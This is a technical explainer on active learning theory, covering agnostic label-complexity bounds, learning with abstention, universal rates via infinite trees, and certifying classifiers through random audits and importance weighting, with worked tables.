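P(|η(x) − 1/2| ≤ t) ≤ constant · t^(α/(1−α)) for every t > 0

for some α between 0 and 1. The larger α is, the rarer the near-coin-flips. Both conditions also assume that the class contains the best possible classifier of any kind.

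*Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) shows that, under this condition, the best passive learner needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε^(2−α) labels in the worst case. The exponent falls from 2 to 1 as α goes from 0 to 1. The proof removes a logarithmic factor that had separated the upper and lower bounds for about twenty years.

Hanneke reports that Castro and Nowak found restricted noise conditions under which the number of labels needed grows more slowly for active learning than for passive learning, sometimes exponentially more slowly. They designed their algorithms for particular classes, including thresholds. Later work, including Hanneke's own, extended such results to general algorithms like A², but only when the disagreement coefficient is small enough.

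The disagreement coefficient θ also appeared in the bounds for arbitrary noise. Their leading term was of order θdβ²/ε², which improved on the passive count of dβ/ε² only if θβ was well below 1. In the noisy setting, θ can be computed using only sets of classifiers that differ from the best one by more than about β, so it is at most about 1/β. For the all-negative interval, θ reaches that value, so θβ is about 1 and the bound shows no saving. For about two decades, the main open question about agnostic active learning was whether this reflected a real limit or only the method of proof.

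### A saving for every class

Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, answers it with a new algorithm that removes the extra factor. For every concept class, the leading term of the optimal label count is smaller than the passive one by a factor proportional to β. Since the passive term is of order (β/ε²)(d + log(1/δ)), the active one is of order

(β²/ε²)(d + log(1/δ))

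This agrees with the lower bound, so no algorithm can do better in the worst case except by a constant.

Hanneke and colleagues say the algorithm works by isolating the regions where the labels vary most. Their own passive algorithm uses a similar strategy. It looks for pairs of classifiers that have nearly the lowest error on the sample but disagree on many examples. The labels must be noisy where the two disagree, because otherwise one classifier would do clearly worse. The passive algorithm sets that region aside, discards classifiers that are now clearly worse than the best, and repeats the search on what is left. It then fits the regions separately.

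Finding such a region helps an active learner because the error of the best classifier, β, limits the region's size. Suppose f and g disagree on a region of probability p. Each example there is a mistake for exactly one of them, so their errors in the region add up to p. Their overall errors are nearly equal and they agree everywhere else, so each has an error of about p/2 in the region. Their overall errors are also close to β, so p can be at most about 2β.

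The learner can then request m labels from this region alone. The usual agnostic guarantee gives an excess error of about √(d/m) within the region, which adds p·√(d/m) to the overall error. To reduce this to ε, the learner needs m = p²d/ε² labels, or at most about 4β²d/ε². The region where plausible classifiers disagree might cover the whole line, but the noisy region, where the learner uses most of its labels, covers only about 2β of it. Outside the noisy region, classifiers with similar errors are also close to each other, and the learner needs far fewer labels to choose among them.

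The term with β²/ε² dominates when β is fixed and ε becomes small, but other terms matter when the noise is low. If β is 0, the leading term vanishes and the problem is noiseless. The worst case then takes at least order min(s, 1/ε) labels, where s is the star number of the class. A bound that holds for every distribution with best error at most β also covers the noiseless distributions, so it must contain a term at least this large. For intervals, s is infinite, so the term is at least of order 1/ε.

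The next table compares these quantities for intervals, where d = 2. It sets all constants to 1 and ignores δ, so it shows only how the terms scale and can't be used to decide how many labels to request.

| Best error β | Excess ε | Passive leading term, dβ/ε² | Active leading term, dβ²/ε² | Noiseless term, 1/ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 2,000 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 200,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 |
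| 0.01 | 0.001 | 20,000 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 2,000,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |

When the best classifier's error β is 0.1, the leading term falls by a factor of ten for any ε. When β is 0.01, it falls by a factor of a hundred, but in the third row the noiseless term is larger than the active leading term and limits the saving to about twentyfold. When β is close to one half, there may be little saving, and whether there is any at a particular ε depends on the constants.

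### What the user can work out in advance

The 2025 bound, which Hanneke and colleagues call minimax, is a worst-case bound. For given values of β, d, ε and δ, the same number of labels is enough whatever the best classifier is and however the data are distributed. Someone who knows the constants and an upper limit on β can therefore calculate this number before requesting any labels. After the learner has used that many labels, the theorem guarantees that the excess error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

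This guarantee is a certificate, but only for the excess error over β. It is more robust than CAL's because it does not require that the class contain a perfect classifier or that the expert always be right.

The user seldom knows β. *Beyond Disagreement-based Agnostic Active Learning* (2014) handles this for an earlier algorithm with a doubling procedure, which keeps increasing the number of labels until the data show that there are enough. Another way is to estimate β first. On the order of (d/ε) log(1/ε) random labels are enough to estimate the lowest error in the class to within a factor of about two, plus or minus ε. Using an estimate that is double the true β multiplies the leading term by four. Ignoring the logarithm, the labels for the estimate are a small part of the total when β is much larger than √ε. Adding ε to a safe upper estimate of β also gives a bound on the error.

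The noiseless theorem does not allow such a calculation, because the point at which its saving begins depends on the unknown target. The 2025 theorem gives a fixed saving of about 1/β, which applies to all distributions with the same β once the leading term dominates. It does not reduce the number of labels needed for a certificate in the noiseless case, where β is 0.

A result like the noiseless one might also hold when labels are noisy. In the coin-flip example, the lean shrinks along with ε, so the hardest distribution differs for each ε. If the distribution is fixed at a 55% lean, the learner needs a certain number of labels to determine which way the coin leans, however small ε is. In *Activized Learning*, Hanneke notes that all agnostic bounds published at the time also applied to self-verifying learners, and asks whether learners without a certificate could do better. He gives a noise-tolerant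 algorithm based on shatterable sets, with an asymptotic label count often much smaller than the earlier bounds.

He also conjectures that activizers exist for certain passive learners under arbitrary label noise. If so, for each fixed distribution, the number of labels needed for active learning would become a vanishing fraction of the number needed for passive learning. The 2025 theorem does not settle the conjecture, because β is constant for a fixed distribution and the theorem therefore saves only a constant factor.

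### Letting the classifier abstain

In the lower bound, the learner uses nearly all its labels to decide what to predict on examples where either prediction would be wrong almost half the time. In many applications, it would be better for the classifier to abstain on these examples and pass them to a person.

If the learner can abstain, the error measure has to include a penalty for abstaining. Chow's error counts a wrong label as 1 and an abstention as 1/2 − γ, where γ is a small number the user chooses. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) gives 0.01 as an example, which makes the penalty for abstaining 0.49, slightly less than the expected error of a coin flip. The learner's excess error is its Chow error minus the ordinary error of the best classifier in the class, which must always answer.

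Return to the group with nearly balanced labels, and let γ = 0.05, so that an abstention costs 0.45. After about 1,540 labels from the group, the learner knows the percentage of positives to within 2.5 points, with 95% confidence. There are two possible outcomes:

- The confidence interval excludes 50%. The learner knows which way the labels lean and predicts that label for the group.
- The interval includes 50%. It then lies entirely between 45% and 55%, so even the best guess would be wrong at least 45% of the time. The learner abstains, which costs no more than guessing.

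In both cases, the learner does at least as well on this group as the best classifier that always answers. The label count of 1,540 does not depend on ε. Because it can abstain, the learner does not have to guess when the lean is 50.05%, where choosing correctly would take about 2.7 million labels.

The number of labels is proportional to 1/γ². With γ = 0.01, the same calculation gives about 38,400 labels. A larger γ reduces the number of labels but also lowers the penalty for abstaining, so the classifier can leave more examples to a person.

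According to *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022), Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021) were the first to show that abstention can make the label count grow only with a power of log(1/ε) in a general noisy setting. Their algorithm maintains a version space and checks whether each example lies in its region of disagreement, but no one knows how to do this efficiently in general. The 2022 paper achieves the same kind of saving with an efficient algorithm. Its learner estimates the probability that each example is positive, along with a range of plausible values. It requests a label only if the range includes 1/2 and extends outside the interval from 1/2 − γ to 1/2 + γ. The final classifier abstains only on examples whose label is close to a coin flip, so it cannot lower its error by avoiding examples that are merely unfamiliar.

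Abstention helps with noise, but it does not help the learner find a hidden interval. A learner that has seen only negative labels could abstain on every stretch it has not examined. But if all the labels are negative, the best classifier makes no mistakes, and each abstention counts as almost half a mistake. To keep its excess error below ε, the learner can abstain on only about 2ε of the line. It has to predict a label everywhere else, where there may still be a narrow interval.

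## How large the savings are, and for which classes

The 2008 theorem guarantees that active learning needs o(1/ε) labels when the labels are correct. This could mean a constant number of labels or only slightly fewer than 1/ε. Balcan and colleagues call the rate exponential if, for every target h\*, the label count is at most

γ(h\*, D) · polylog(1/(εδ))

where γ is a finite number that may depend on the target and the data distribution, but not on ε or δ. They prove this for several familiar classes by dividing each class into subclasses and running the aggregation procedure. Each of these classes also contains targets that need order 1/ε labels to certify.

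### Classes with exponential savings

For unions of up to k intervals, the subclasses again group the targets by the number of intervals they need. Within each subclass, for any data distribution, the disagreement coefficient θ is at most proportional to k + 1/w, where w is the smallest nonzero probability among the target's positive and negative pieces.

A decision tree classifies an example by testing one feature at a time, such as whether feature 3 is above 0.7. Each test splits a box of examples in two, and each final box, called a leaf, gets one label. Balcan and colleagues allow any finite number of leaves and assume that the data are uniform on a cube. A large enough tree can label any finite set of distinct points in any way, so this class has infinite VC dimension and the o(1/ε) theorem doesn't cover it. But CAL can learn the subclass of trees that need exactly i leaves at an exponential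 rate, and aggregation extends this rate to the whole class. Certifying any of these trees takes order 1/ε labels, because a larger tree could differ from it only in one small box, which could be anywhere in the cube.

The 2008 argument needs only a finite θ for each tree and doesn't calculate it. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (Soltani Moakhar, Laoaron and colleagues, 2026) gives the first explicit bound. On a grid of N data points, θ is at most of order (ln N)^d for every tree of depth at most d, provided that no path through a tree tests the same feature twice.

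If a tree can test the same feature more than once on a path, it can cut a thin slice out of the middle of the data. On a 100 × 100 × 100 grid, the tree that is positive only where feature 1 equals 50 differs from the all-negative tree on 1% of the points. Such slices together cover the whole grid, so θ is at least 100. If each feature appears only once on a path, a tree can cut off only boxes that reach the edges. With two features, the boxes of probability 0.01 at one corner together cover only 6% of the square.

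Their algorithm doesn't assume that a perfect tree exists, and its label count grows only as a power of ln N. However, the bound includes the factor (ln N)^(2d+2), which for d = 3 alone exceeds N until there are about 200 billion data points, so the bound doesn't guarantee any saving on smaller datasets.

For linear separators in n dimensions, with data uniform on a sphere, two subclasses are enough. One contains the separators that leave all the data on one side, and the other contains the rest. In the second, θ is finite by the earlier bound of order √n/λ, where λ is the probability of the rarer label.

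The factor 1/λ arises for the same reason as 1/w with intervals. If a separator cuts off a small cap of the sphere, replacing it with a tiny cap anywhere else changes only slightly more than λ of the labels. Tilting the separator also changes few labels when the cap is small. Balcan and colleagues show that two separators at an angle α, with rarer-label probabilities λ and λ′, disagree on at least

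max{ |λ − λ′|, (2α/π) · min(λ, λ′) }

of the data. For a separator through the centre, another separator that differs on at most 0.0001 of the data can be tilted by at most 0.018 degrees. For λ = 0.001, the bound allows a tilt of up to 10 degrees.

The factor √n appears here, as it does for separators through the origin, because a narrow band around a sphere contains a larger share of the surface in higher dimensions. On a sphere of radius 1, the band within 0.01 of a plane through the centre contains 1% of the surface in three dimensions and about 8% in 100 dimensions.

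CAL needs about θ·d labels and a passive learner needs about d/ε, so CAL starts saving labels when ε falls below roughly λ/√n, ignoring constants and logarithms. For n = 100 and λ = 0.001, that threshold is an error rate of 0.0001. The user can't calculate the threshold in advance because they don't know λ.

These results also hold for some non-uniform distributions. If a new distribution keeps every region's probability between a fixed fraction and a fixed multiple of its old value, the learner can discard some unlabelled examples so that the rest follow the old distribution. It can also handle a mixture of two distributions by learning under each one separately and returning a classifier close to both results.

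### A tree with no exponential rate

Finite VC dimension alone doesn't guarantee an exponential rate. In the counterexample by Balcan and colleagues, the examples are the nodes of an infinite tree. Each target labels the nodes on one infinite path from the root positive and all others negative.

This class has VC dimension 1 because no two nodes can receive all four labellings. If one node lies below another, the lower node can't be positive when the upper one is negative. If neither lies below the other, they can't both be positive.

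Suppose the learner has found the positive node at one level. Exactly one of its children is positive, and a negative label on one child rules out only that child, so the learner has to try them one at a time. The construction gives each node so many children, and each child so little probability, that this search is long compared with log(1/ε).

To set up a new level, let M be the number of nodes in the level above and ℓ the total probability of the new level. Give each node above c = M/ℓ children. The new level then has M²/ℓ nodes, each with probability

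p = ℓ²/M² = 1/c²

so the number of children to search is 1/√p. The total probabilities of the levels can be any positive numbers that add up to 1. The table below uses 1/2 for the root and then 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. (The worked numbers in this section are direct calculations unless the text names a source.)

| Level | Children to search | Probability of each node | Labels that always find the path to this level |
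|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 in 16 | 3 |
| 2 | 32 | 1 in 1,024 | 34 |
| 3 | 2,048 | 1 in 4.2 million | 2,081 |
| 4 | 8,388,608 | 1 in 70 trillion | 8,390,688 |

To get its error rate below 1 in 4.2 million, the learner must find the positive node at level 3. Even if it knows the path to level 2, it needs at least 1,945 labels to find a randomly chosen positive child with 95% probability. The same search recurs at every level and always takes on the order of 1/√ε labels. For any learner, some path is hard in this way at infinitely many levels, so no learner achieves a label complexity of o(1/√ε) for every target.

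The number of labels needed rises in steps as the target error falls. After 34 labels, the learner can predict negative for everything below level 2 with an error just over 1 in 4.2 million, and it needs no more labels until the user asks for a lower error. The learner can also compute this error exactly, because every path has one positive node at each level and the nodes' probabilities are known. For this class, finding an accurate classifier is as hard as certifying it, whereas for intervals only certifying was hard.

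The construction extends to any rate φ(ε) that is o(1/ε) and grows without limit as ε shrinks. Each node gets ⌊φ(p)⌋ children, each of probability p. If the level above has M nodes, the new level has total probability of about M·p·φ(p). Because φ is o(1/ε), p·φ(p) goes to zero as p does, so the level fits within its share of the total probability when p is small enough. Finding the positive child takes order φ(p) labels, and no learner can achieve a label complexity of o(φ(ε)) for all targets.

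For example, let φ(ε) = 1/(ε log₂(1/ε)). The first level can again have four nodes, each with probability 1/16. On the second level, each parent has about 134 million children, each with a probability of 1 in 4.3 billion. To get the error below that probability, the learner needs on the order of 134 million labels, only 32 times fewer than 1/ε. This factor grows at deeper levels, but another choice of φ makes it grow more slowly. If we know only that the VC dimension is finite, o(1/ε) is therefore the best possible guarantee.

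Balcan and colleagues call such distributions "somewhat contrived" but note that similar ones exist for ordinary classes, including linear separators and axis-aligned rectangles in the plane.

### Four possible rates

The 2008 paper left open which learning problems have an exponential rate. *Universal Rates for Active Learning* (Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) answers this for concept classes when the guarantee must hold for every data distribution. It measures the average error after n labels, where n now counts labels instead of dimensions. Reaching error ε takes on the order of log(1/ε) labels at a rate of e^(−n), and on the order of 1/ε labels at a rate of 1/n.

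A class is learnable at rate R if a single learner's average error after n labels is at most C·R(cn) for every target and distribution, where the constants C and c may depend on the target and distribution. The learner may use any number of unlabelled examples but must choose that number in advance. Under this definition, every concept class has one of four rates, and three kinds of infinite tree determine which.

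**Arbitrarily fast.** A Littlestone tree has one example at each node and two branches below it, one for each label. For every finite path, some classifier in the class must agree with all the labels along it. Thresholds on the real line have an infinite Littlestone tree because there is always another point between the current bounds. Thresholds on the whole numbers 1, 2, 3, ... have no infinite tree. For example, if the root is 10, a positive label there leaves only ten possible cut-offs, so the tree cannot continue forever below that branch.

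A class without an infinite Littlestone tree can be learned at an arbitrarily fast rate. For thresholds on the whole numbers, the learner requests labels for larger and larger numbers until one is positive, then chooses among the finitely many cut-offs that remain. *Universal Rates for Interactive Learning* (Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for any class without such a tree, a learner that knows the data distribution reaches zero error after finitely many labels. A learner that doesn't know the distribution may find that its pool lacks an example it needs, but a larger pool makes this as unlikely as desired.

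Active learning can also produce savings for some classes of infinite VC dimension. Suppose there are groups of 1, 2, 3, ... examples, and each classifier is positive only on some members of a single group. Each group is finite, but there is no maximum group size, so no worst-case guarantee is possible. Once the learner sees a positive label, however, it knows which group contains all the positives and can request labels for the whole group.

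**Exponential.** In a star tree, each node at level k has k labelled points and k branches. Each branch reverses the label of one point and keeps the others. For every finite path, some classifier must agree with the labels along it. An infinite star tree therefore requires ever larger star sets that remain possible given all the earlier labels.

If a class has an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite star tree, its best rate is e^(−n). Intervals on the real line are an example, although their star number is infinite. By the second level of any star tree, at least one branch includes a positive label. The learner then has only two endpoints to find. This reduces the star number to 4, so the tree can't continue for long below that branch.

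The algorithm for this group uses the same idea, spending half of its labels on random examples and looking for a pattern that the target's labels never follow. For intervals, if every label so far is negative, the pattern would be any set of labels that includes a positive. The algorithm keeps only the classifiers that avoid the pattern, and this set has some finite star number s. An earlier algorithm for classes with finite star numbers can then label a pool that grows exponentially with n. For a class of VC dimension d, the error falls like d·e^(−cn/s), where c is a universal constant. The learner infers from a sample that the target avoids the pattern, so it may be wrong, and s depends on the unknown target.

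**Slightly faster than 1/n.** Like a star tree, a VCL (Vapnik–Chervonenkis–Littlestone) tree has k points in each node at level k, but it has a branch for each of their 2^k possible labellings. A class with an infinite star tree but no infinite VCL tree is learnable at a rate of o(1/n), but no faster rate holds for all distributions.

Linear separators in two or more dimensions belong to this group. We can build the next level of a star tree from a separator that fits all the earlier labels with some margin, by placing the new points along a slightly curved arc that bulges towards the separator. A small tilt or shift of the separator can then cut off any one of these points without changing an earlier label.

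Hanneke and colleagues prove that no faster rate is possible by choosing a random path through the star tree and putting the data on its nodes. Suppose one node has K points with total probability p. With K/8 labels, the learner will probably miss the one point whose label is reversed, which leaves an error of order p/K. If K is large enough, this error exceeds any proposed rate of o(1/n). The sizes of successive nodes grow so quickly that this happens for infinitely many label budgets.

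Linear separators have an exponential rate in the 2008 paper because the data there are uniform on a sphere. The 2024 classification must also cover distributions like the one just described, so it doesn't determine the rate for a particular distribution. Hanneke and colleagues also leave open whether the same four rates hold when the learner knows the distribution.

If a class has an infinite VCL tree, learning can be arbitrarily slow, meaning that no rate holds for every target and distribution. An example is the class of all classifiers on the whole numbers, where one number's label gives no information about any other's.

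In *A Theory of Universal Learning*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) had already found three possible rates for passive learning with classes of at least three classifiers. The next table compares them with the active rates.

| Infinite trees in the class | Example | Passive rate | Active rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Littlestone tree | Thresholds on whole numbers | e^(−n) | Arbitrarily fast |
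| Littlestone tree, no star tree | Intervals on the real line | 1/n | e^(−n) |
| Star tree, no VCL tree | Linear separators in the plane | 1/n | o(1/n) |
| VCL tree | All classifiers on whole numbers | Arbitrarily slow | Arbitrarily slow |

Active learning improves the rate in every row except the last. The third row is separate only because the expert answers one label at a time. The 2022 paper on interactive learning shows that classes in this row also have a rate of e^(−n) if the learner may ask any yes-or-no question about the data. For example, a learner looking for the one reversed label among a million points may have to request nearly a million labels. If it can repeatedly ask whether the reversed point is in the first half of the remaining points, it needs only 20 questions.

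The table gives the rates of the best learners, which ordinary methods may not achieve. Bousquet and colleagues describe a class built on groups of 2, 4, 8, ... examples, in which each classifier is positive on at least half of one group. The best passive rate for this class is e^(−n). But if all the labels are negative, a learner that returns any classifier consistent with them may return one that is positive on unseen examples, and its error can then fall arbitrarily slowly. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2024) lists further classes where this happens, including some whose best passive rate is 1/n.

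For noisy labels, *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* gives four passive rates for the excess error: e^(−n), e^(−o(n)), o(n^(−1/2)) and arbitrarily slow.

### What a target-dependent constant hides

The classification is based on what Bousquet and colleagues call universal rates, as opposed to the uniform rates of worst-case analysis. The two definitions differ only in the order of their conditions. If P stands for a target together with a data distribution, and the learner is fixed, they are:

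- **Uniform:** there are constants C and c such that, for every P, the average error is at most C·R(cn) for all n.
- **Universal:** for every P, there are constants C and c such that the average error is at most C·R(cn) for all n.

Under the uniform definition, a user who knows the constants can calculate the bound in advance. Under the universal definition, the constants depend on P, so the user knows the shape of the error curve but can't calculate its value for any particular n.

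Suppose a passive learner's error is 1/n and an active learner's error is ½e^(−n/τ), where τ depends on the target. The table shows the active learner's error for two possible targets.

| Labels n | Passive error | Active error, τ = 50 | Active error, τ = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.068 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.000000001 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | practically 0 | 0.068 |
| 100,000 | 0.00001 | practically 0 | 0.000000001 |

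The active curve stays below the passive one after about 239 labels if τ = 50, and after about 50,700 if τ = 5,000. Both targets have an exponential rate. A user with 1,000 labels who doesn't know τ can't tell whether the active learner is almost perfect or wrong on 41% of examples. The learner could also train a passive classifier and compare the two, which limits the loss if τ is large but doesn't show where the curves cross.

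An error bound that holds for all targets must lie above every target's error curve. Suppose a learner searches for an interval of width 1/k by labelling random points. After n labels, the average error from missing the interval is about (1/k)e^(−n/k). This falls exponentially for any fixed k, but for a given n it is largest at k = n, where it is about 0.37/n. The worst width changes with n, so the largest error across all the curves falls only as 1/n. If the constants can't depend on the target, the exponential rate is lost, and the true and verifiable label counts no longer differ.

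Bousquet and colleagues argue that universal rates are closer to how people use machine learning. The data source usually stays the same while the user collects more examples, so there is no reason to let the worst target change with n. They also point out that a learning curve measured in practice describes a single data source. But like true label complexity, universal rates are more useful for comparing algorithms than for deciding whether 1,000 labels are enough.

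A result in the 2008 paper identifies what a user would need to know to make that decision. Suppose a learner reaches error ε on target h after γ(log(1/(εδ)))^k labels, where γ and k depend on h. Balcan and colleagues put all the targets for which both γ and k are at most i into a group Cᵢ. If the user knows that the target is in Cᵢ, the learner can return the classifier in Cᵢ closest to its original answer. After t labels, the error of this classifier is at most

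(2/δ) · exp(−(t/i)^(1/i))

with probability at least 1 − δ. This is a certificate, and the number of labels it takes grows only with a power of log(1/ε). For every problem with an exponential rate, a valid upper limit on two constants is therefore enough to make the fast rate verifiable.

The number of labels needed for the certificate depends heavily on that limit, i. At δ = 0.05, certifying an error of 0.01 takes 138 labels if i = 2, but about 196,000 if i = 5. Like the other certificates that assume a subclass, this one may be false if the target is outside that subclass.

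## Buying the certificate separately with a random audit

An audit provides a certificate without any assumptions about the target. The learner first finishes its classifier using any method. The expert then labels a fresh random sample, and the user counts the classifier's mistakes on it.

### How many labels an audit takes

Suppose the classifier's true error is above ε. Each random example then has a chance greater than ε of revealing a mistake, so the chance that m examples reveal none is below (1 − ε)^m. A sample without mistakes therefore certifies an error of at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ, if

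(1 − ε)^m ≤ δ

About (1/ε) ln(1/δ) labels are enough for the audit. A passive learner needs the same number of random labels to learn a threshold, for example 299 at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

If the user is willing to accept one mistake, the left side becomes the probability of at most one mistake, (1 − ε)^m + mε(1 − ε)^(m−1). Accepting two mistakes adds the term ½m(m − 1)ε²(1 − ε)^(m−2). The table gives the audit sizes for δ = 0.05. Its last two columns show how often a classifier that is better than required passes the audit for ε = 0.01. (The worked numbers in this section are direct calculations unless the text names a source.)

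| Mistakes allowed | Labels, ε = 0.01 | Labels, ε = 0.001 | Passes if true error is 0.005 | Passes if true error is 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 | 39% | 97% |

A classifier with half the permitted error fails the 299-label audit 78% of the time. To pass such a classifier at least 80% of the time, the user would need an audit of about 1,940 labels that allows 12 mistakes. Training the classifier further usually takes fewer labels. For an interval of width 0.2, the two-phase learner needs only 14 more labels to reduce the error from 0.01 to 0.0001. At the lower error, the classifier passes the 299-label audit at least 97% of the time.

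The user must choose the number of permitted mistakes before the audit. If they plan to allow none in 299 labels, but respond to a single mistake by extending the sample to 473 and accepting the classifier if they find no more, a classifier with an error of 0.01 passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. It is safer to keep the 299 labels and report a weaker bound. With 95% confidence, one mistake in 299 labels limits the error to about 1.6%, and two mistakes limit it to about 2.1%.

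*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar test for a classifier that someone else has trained. The verifier accepts the classifier if it gets at most 0.9ε of a random sample wrong. With probability at least 0.9, the test accepts a classifier with error up to 0.8ε and rejects one with error above ε. The paper uses Hoeffding's inequality to show that order 1/ε² labels are enough, or about 1.15 million at ε = 0.01. The inequality is loose when errors are rare, and a normal approximation to the binomial distribution gives about 16,000.

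An audit doesn't require the target to be in the concept class or the labels to be noiseless. It measures how often the classifier disagrees with the expert, so the expert's mistakes count against the classifier. The audit examples must come from the same distribution as the data the user will classify.

### What is left of the saving

The audit takes order 1/ε labels, so the total number of labels can no longer be logarithmic in 1/ε. But the audit's size does not depend on the VC dimension d, whereas the general guarantee for passive learning requires a number of labels proportional to d/ε. When d is large, active learning followed by an audit can still use far fewer labels than passive learning.

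For example, let the class contain unions of up to 60 intervals, so that d = 120. The target has 50 intervals, each 0.01 wide, with gaps of 0.01 between them. An active learner can find every interval and gap with 199 evenly spaced labels, then use binary search to locate the 100 endpoints. The table assumes that the learner trains to an error of at most ε/10, which gives it at least a 74% chance of passing the audit.

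A passive learner can place each end-point halfway between neighbouring examples with different labels. After m random labels, it misses each end-point by about 1/(2m) on average, so its total error is about 50/m.

| Error rate ε | Active training | Audit | Active total | Passive training, average error ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 999 | 299 | 1,298 | 5,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,399 | 2,995 | 4,394 | 50,000 |
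| 0.0001 | 1,699 | 29,956 | 31,655 | 500,000 |

As ε shrinks, the active learner's advantage levels off at a factor of about 17. The passive column does not include an audit, which the passive learner would also need unless it relied on the larger general guarantee.

If the target has only one interval, the passive learner needs about 1/ε random labels for training, fewer than the roughly 3/ε in the audit. When both learners use an audit, active learning reduces the total number of labels by only about a quarter.

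Even spacing is a poor choice here, although it certified a single interval with a third as many labels as a random audit. The class allows ten more intervals than the target has, and all ten could go undetected between neighbouring labels. Ruling out a total error of ε would take about 10/ε evenly spaced labels.

### Training and auditing in rounds

The user doesn't know in advance how much training the classifier needs before it can pass. They can start with a small training budget and double it after each failed audit. Let

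mᵢ = ⌈(1/ε) ln(i(i + 1)/δ)⌉

be the size of the audit in round i. The round has three steps:

1. Train from scratch with 2^(i−1) · m₁ label requests.
2. Label mᵢ fresh random examples and compare the labels with the classifier's predictions.
3. If there are no mistakes, stop and certify an error of at most ε. Otherwise, go to the next round.

A classifier with error above ε passes the audit in round i with probability at most δ/(i(i + 1)). These probabilities add up to at most δ over all rounds, because 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + ... = 1. The certificate is therefore valid for every target and every training method. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first three rounds take the following numbers of labels:

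| Round | Training | Audit | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 369 | 369 | 738 |
| 2 | 738 | 479 | 1,955 |
| 3 | 1,476 | 549 | 3,980 |

The total depends on how quickly the learner reaches an error low enough to pass. An audit of m labels passes a classifier with error 1/(20m) at least 95% of the time. Let S be the number of labels after which the learner's error is that low with 95% probability, and let r be the first round with a training budget of at least S. The procedure stops by the end of round r with probability at least 90%.

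For δ below 1/4, no audit is larger than the training budget in the same round, and the training budgets double. All the labels up to and including round r therefore number less than four times that round's training budget. If r is greater than 1, the previous budget was below S, so this budget is below 2S. The total is at most

max{2m₁, 8S}

This bound is a direct derivation, not a published theorem. Goldwasser and colleagues describe auditing a finished classifier, but not the repeated doubling.

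For a class of finite VC dimension, Balcan and colleagues' theorem gives a learner with S = o(1/ε). Once ε is small enough, S is below m₁ and one round is usually sufficient. The total is then about (2/ε) ln(2/δ), whatever the VC dimension. How small ε must be still depends on the target, but the user doesn't need to know this threshold, because the audit shows when to stop.

### Why the learner's own labels cannot replace the audit

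An active learner can't reliably measure its classifier's error with the labels it requested during training, because it didn't choose those examples at random. For example, if the two-phase learner has missed a second interval of width 0.2, its classifier agrees with all 30 requested labels but has an error of at least 0.2.

The bias can also go the other way. *Active Testing* (2021) points out that labelling the examples on which a model is least certain will probably overstate its error, since those examples tend to be harder than average.

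A learner can correct the bias if it chooses examples at random with known probabilities. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, give a method that looks at the unlabelled examples one at a time. For each example x_t, the learner picks a probability p_t, which may depend on everything it has seen so far. It then requests the label with that probability. If it does, Q_t = 1, and otherwise Q_t = 0. After T examples, the estimated error of a classifier h is

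(1/T) · Σ (Q_t / p_t) · 1[h(x_t) is wrong]

The last factor is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct prediction. A mistake that the learner had a one-in-ten chance of labelling counts as ten, to make up for the nine similar ones it probably missed. Q_t/p_t averages 1, so the estimate equals the true error on average.

Importance weighting requires every example to have a positive probability of being labeled. CAL never requests a label where all the remaining classifiers agree, so weighting its sample cannot expose a mistake they share. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* notes that samples from such learners are biased and can't be freely reused with another algorithm or concept class. Its own algorithm gives every example a positive probability, so the weighted sample provides unbiased error estimates even for classifiers outside the learner's class.

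An unbiased estimate can still be unreliable. Suppose the pool has 10,000 examples, including 10 mistakes in a region where the learner labels each example with probability 0.01. The true error is 0.001. There is a 90% chance that the learner labels none of the mistakes and estimates the error as 0. If it labels one, that mistake has a weight of 100, and the estimate is 0.01. Every estimate is therefore either 0 or at least ten times the true error, even though the average is correct.

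The variance of a term in the sum can be as large as 1/p_t. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford show that if every probability is at least p_min, the number of labels is at most 2/p_min² times the number needed for passive learning. With p_min = 0.1, this worst-case factor is 200.

Their main algorithm avoids such large variances by setting p_t to the largest difference in loss between any two remaining classifiers on x_t. This keeps the weighted differences between classifiers small, so the learner can compare them accurately. But p_t is 0 where all the remaining classifiers agree, so the learner can find out from the sample which of two classifiers is better without finding out how good either is, as in the comparisons in Balcan and colleagues' aggregation procedure.

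Weighting also doesn't reduce the number of labels needed to rule out hidden mistakes. If the learner labels each example in an apparently easy region with probability p, a mistaken stretch of probability ε stays hidden after n examples with probability (1 − εp)^n. This probability falls to δ when n is about ln(1/δ)/(εp). The learner labels a fraction p of those examples, so if the easy region covers nearly all the data, the learner needs about ln(1/δ)/ε labels whatever p is, the same number as in the ordinary audit.

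### Reusing an audit set

The procedure above uses a fresh audit in every round because a classifier can pass a reused one without being accurate. Suppose the expert labels 299 examples once, the classifier gets three of them wrong, and the learner corrects those three before repeating the same test. The classifier will pass even if it is still wrong on the rest of the region around each mistake. A learner could even memorize all 299 labels and pass with any error rate.

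Testing many classifiers is also risky, even if none of them has been trained on the audit set. If 20 classifiers each have a 5% chance of passing wrongly, and these events are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one does. Dividing δ among the classifiers solves this problem, but only if they don't depend on the audit labels.

The learner can safely reuse the audit set if it finds out only that it has failed, not which examples it got wrong or how many. It would then produce the same sequence of classifiers for any audit set that they all fail, so the calculation that divides δ among the rounds still holds. The set must be large enough for the smaller share of δ in each later round.

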